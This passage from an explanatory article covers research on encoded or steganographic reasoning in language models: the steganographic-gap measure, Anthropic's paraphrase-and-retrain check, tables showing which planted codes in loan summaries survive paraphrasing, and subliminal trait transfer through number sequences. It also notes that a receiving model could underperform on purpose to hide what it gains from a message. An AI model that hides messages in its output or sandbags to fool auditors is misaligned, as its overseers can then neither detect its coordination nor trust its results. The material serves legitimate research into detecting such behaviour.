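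Surface style can affect this measure too. The gap for one of the loan codes was 52 points, and its summaries were unlike those the sentinel had trained on. When Anwar and colleagues had the sentinel rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which cut the gap to about 35 points. About a third of the original gap therefore came from unfamiliar prose.

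The definition also requires each agent's best possible score, while experiments measure only the score a particular prompt produces. In the coin test, random guessing would be right half the time, so an agent performing as well as possible could gain at most 50 points from the text. The reported gain of 52 points means that without the text, one receiver did worse than guessing. That discrepancy is small, but a receiver could also perform badly on purpose to hide the benefit it gets from a message. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do inconspicuously, because the receiver would have to match the sentinel's level without knowing which sentinel the auditor was using.

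So far, all the evidence for the measure comes from codes that researchers built or deliberately trained into models. This is the same kind of transfer problem that ordinary monitors have, but it seems less serious here. A monitor that looks for clumsy wording has nothing to detect in a fluent message, but a useful fluent message should still help its receiver more than the sentinel. It is still unclear whether researchers can measure that advantage for a code they didn't design.

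### Paraphrasing the reasoning and training on it

Anthropic has tried another way to look for encoded reasoning without knowing the code. The idea is to rewrite a model's reasoning in different words and see whether it is still as useful. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) describes the check on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

1. Collect 10,000 pieces of the model's reasoning that led to correct answers on maths problems.
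2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them in a standard style.
3. Train one copy of the original base model on the unaltered reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If the original wording carried hidden steps that the model needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse. On 1,500 attempts at problems from MATH, a standard set of maths questions, the two copies had very similar accuracy. Anthropic concluded that encoded reasoning did not contribute significantly to the model's performance on these problems.

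The check trains new copies because paraphrasing the model's reasoning while it works is itself disruptive. In an exploratory test, asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, without paraphrasing them, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%.

Training has confounds of its own, and Anthropic names several. The paraphraser may leave the code intact, which would make the two copies perform equally well even if the code mattered. In the other direction, a paraphrase in an unusual style may be harder for the base model to learn, so performance could fall without any hidden code. Another version of the paraphrases, made in separate chunks, had a less consistent style and did give worse results, especially with small models. (Some of that difference may come from looser filtering.)

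Paraphrasing can also change the content of the reasoning, not only its style. In one of the published examples, the original says "Actually, hang on" before checking a calculation, and the paraphrase says "This is wrong". The calculation was correct, so the paraphraser turned a doubt into a false statement.

Anwar and colleagues tested how well paraphrasing removes known codes. They used the six codes from the loan experiment, in which each summary indicated whether the applicant was English or Welsh. A mild paraphraser used instructions adapted from Anthropic's, and an aggressive one had instructions to disrupt every possible code while keeping the meaning. The table shows how often a trained decoder still got the loan decision right:

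| How the summary carried the code | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or lowercase headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral report, or a sceptical one with invented risk categories | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

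The mild paraphraser reliably removed only one of the six codes. The aggressive one disrupted the first four but barely affected the last two, in which the content itself carries the signal. No paraphraser could remove such a code and preserve the meaning faithfully.

Aggressive rewriting also damaged the summaries. A language model compared 600 of them with their originals and judged that 16% had lost or changed relevant content, compared with about 3% for the mild version. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. When ordinary summaries with no hidden code were aggressively paraphrased, a decoder became more likely to accept applicants, probably because the vague wording left out some of the bad news.

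Equal performance after paraphrasing can therefore mean that there was no code or that the code survived, and worse performance can mean that the paraphraser removed a code or useful content. These results don't show that Anthropic's conclusion was wrong. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they planted the codes, that codes which arise during training may be more fragile, and that maths offers less room than loan summaries for hiding a signal in the meaning. They also didn't repeat the retraining step, so they tested the assumption behind the check rather than the whole procedure.

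The steganographic gap can help show whether a paraphraser worked. If it removed the code, the receiver should lose its advantage over a sentinel that reads the same paraphrases. After aggressive rewriting, the gap was still 42 and 30 points for the two codes based on meaning. For the "employment" or "job" code, the gap fell from 28 to −32 points because the decoder kept using a code that no longer worked. An ideal decoder would have ignored the broken code, so the negative figure again reflects the particular decoder used.

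### A signal that nobody encoded

Retraining can also pass on information that no sender intended to hide. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained another copy of the same base model on the remaining sequences. That copy also came to prefer owls. The effect generally did not appear when the two models had different base models.

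The content filters missed the signal because the numbers had no visible connection with owls. Nobody had chosen a payload or a code, so this was not steganography in the usual sense. A monitor that looks for awkward wording has nothing to examine in a list of numbers. Measuring the steganographic gap by showing the list to two models could also miss an effect that appears only after training.

A closer equivalent would be to train two models on the same numbers, one built on the writer's base model and one on a different base model, and see whether only the first acquires the trait. This comparison also matters for the paraphrase check, which trains a base model on reasoning from its own descendant, because the descendant's traits could pass to the base model along with the reasoning. Having a different model paraphrase the text may prevent this, but researchers would have to test that separately.
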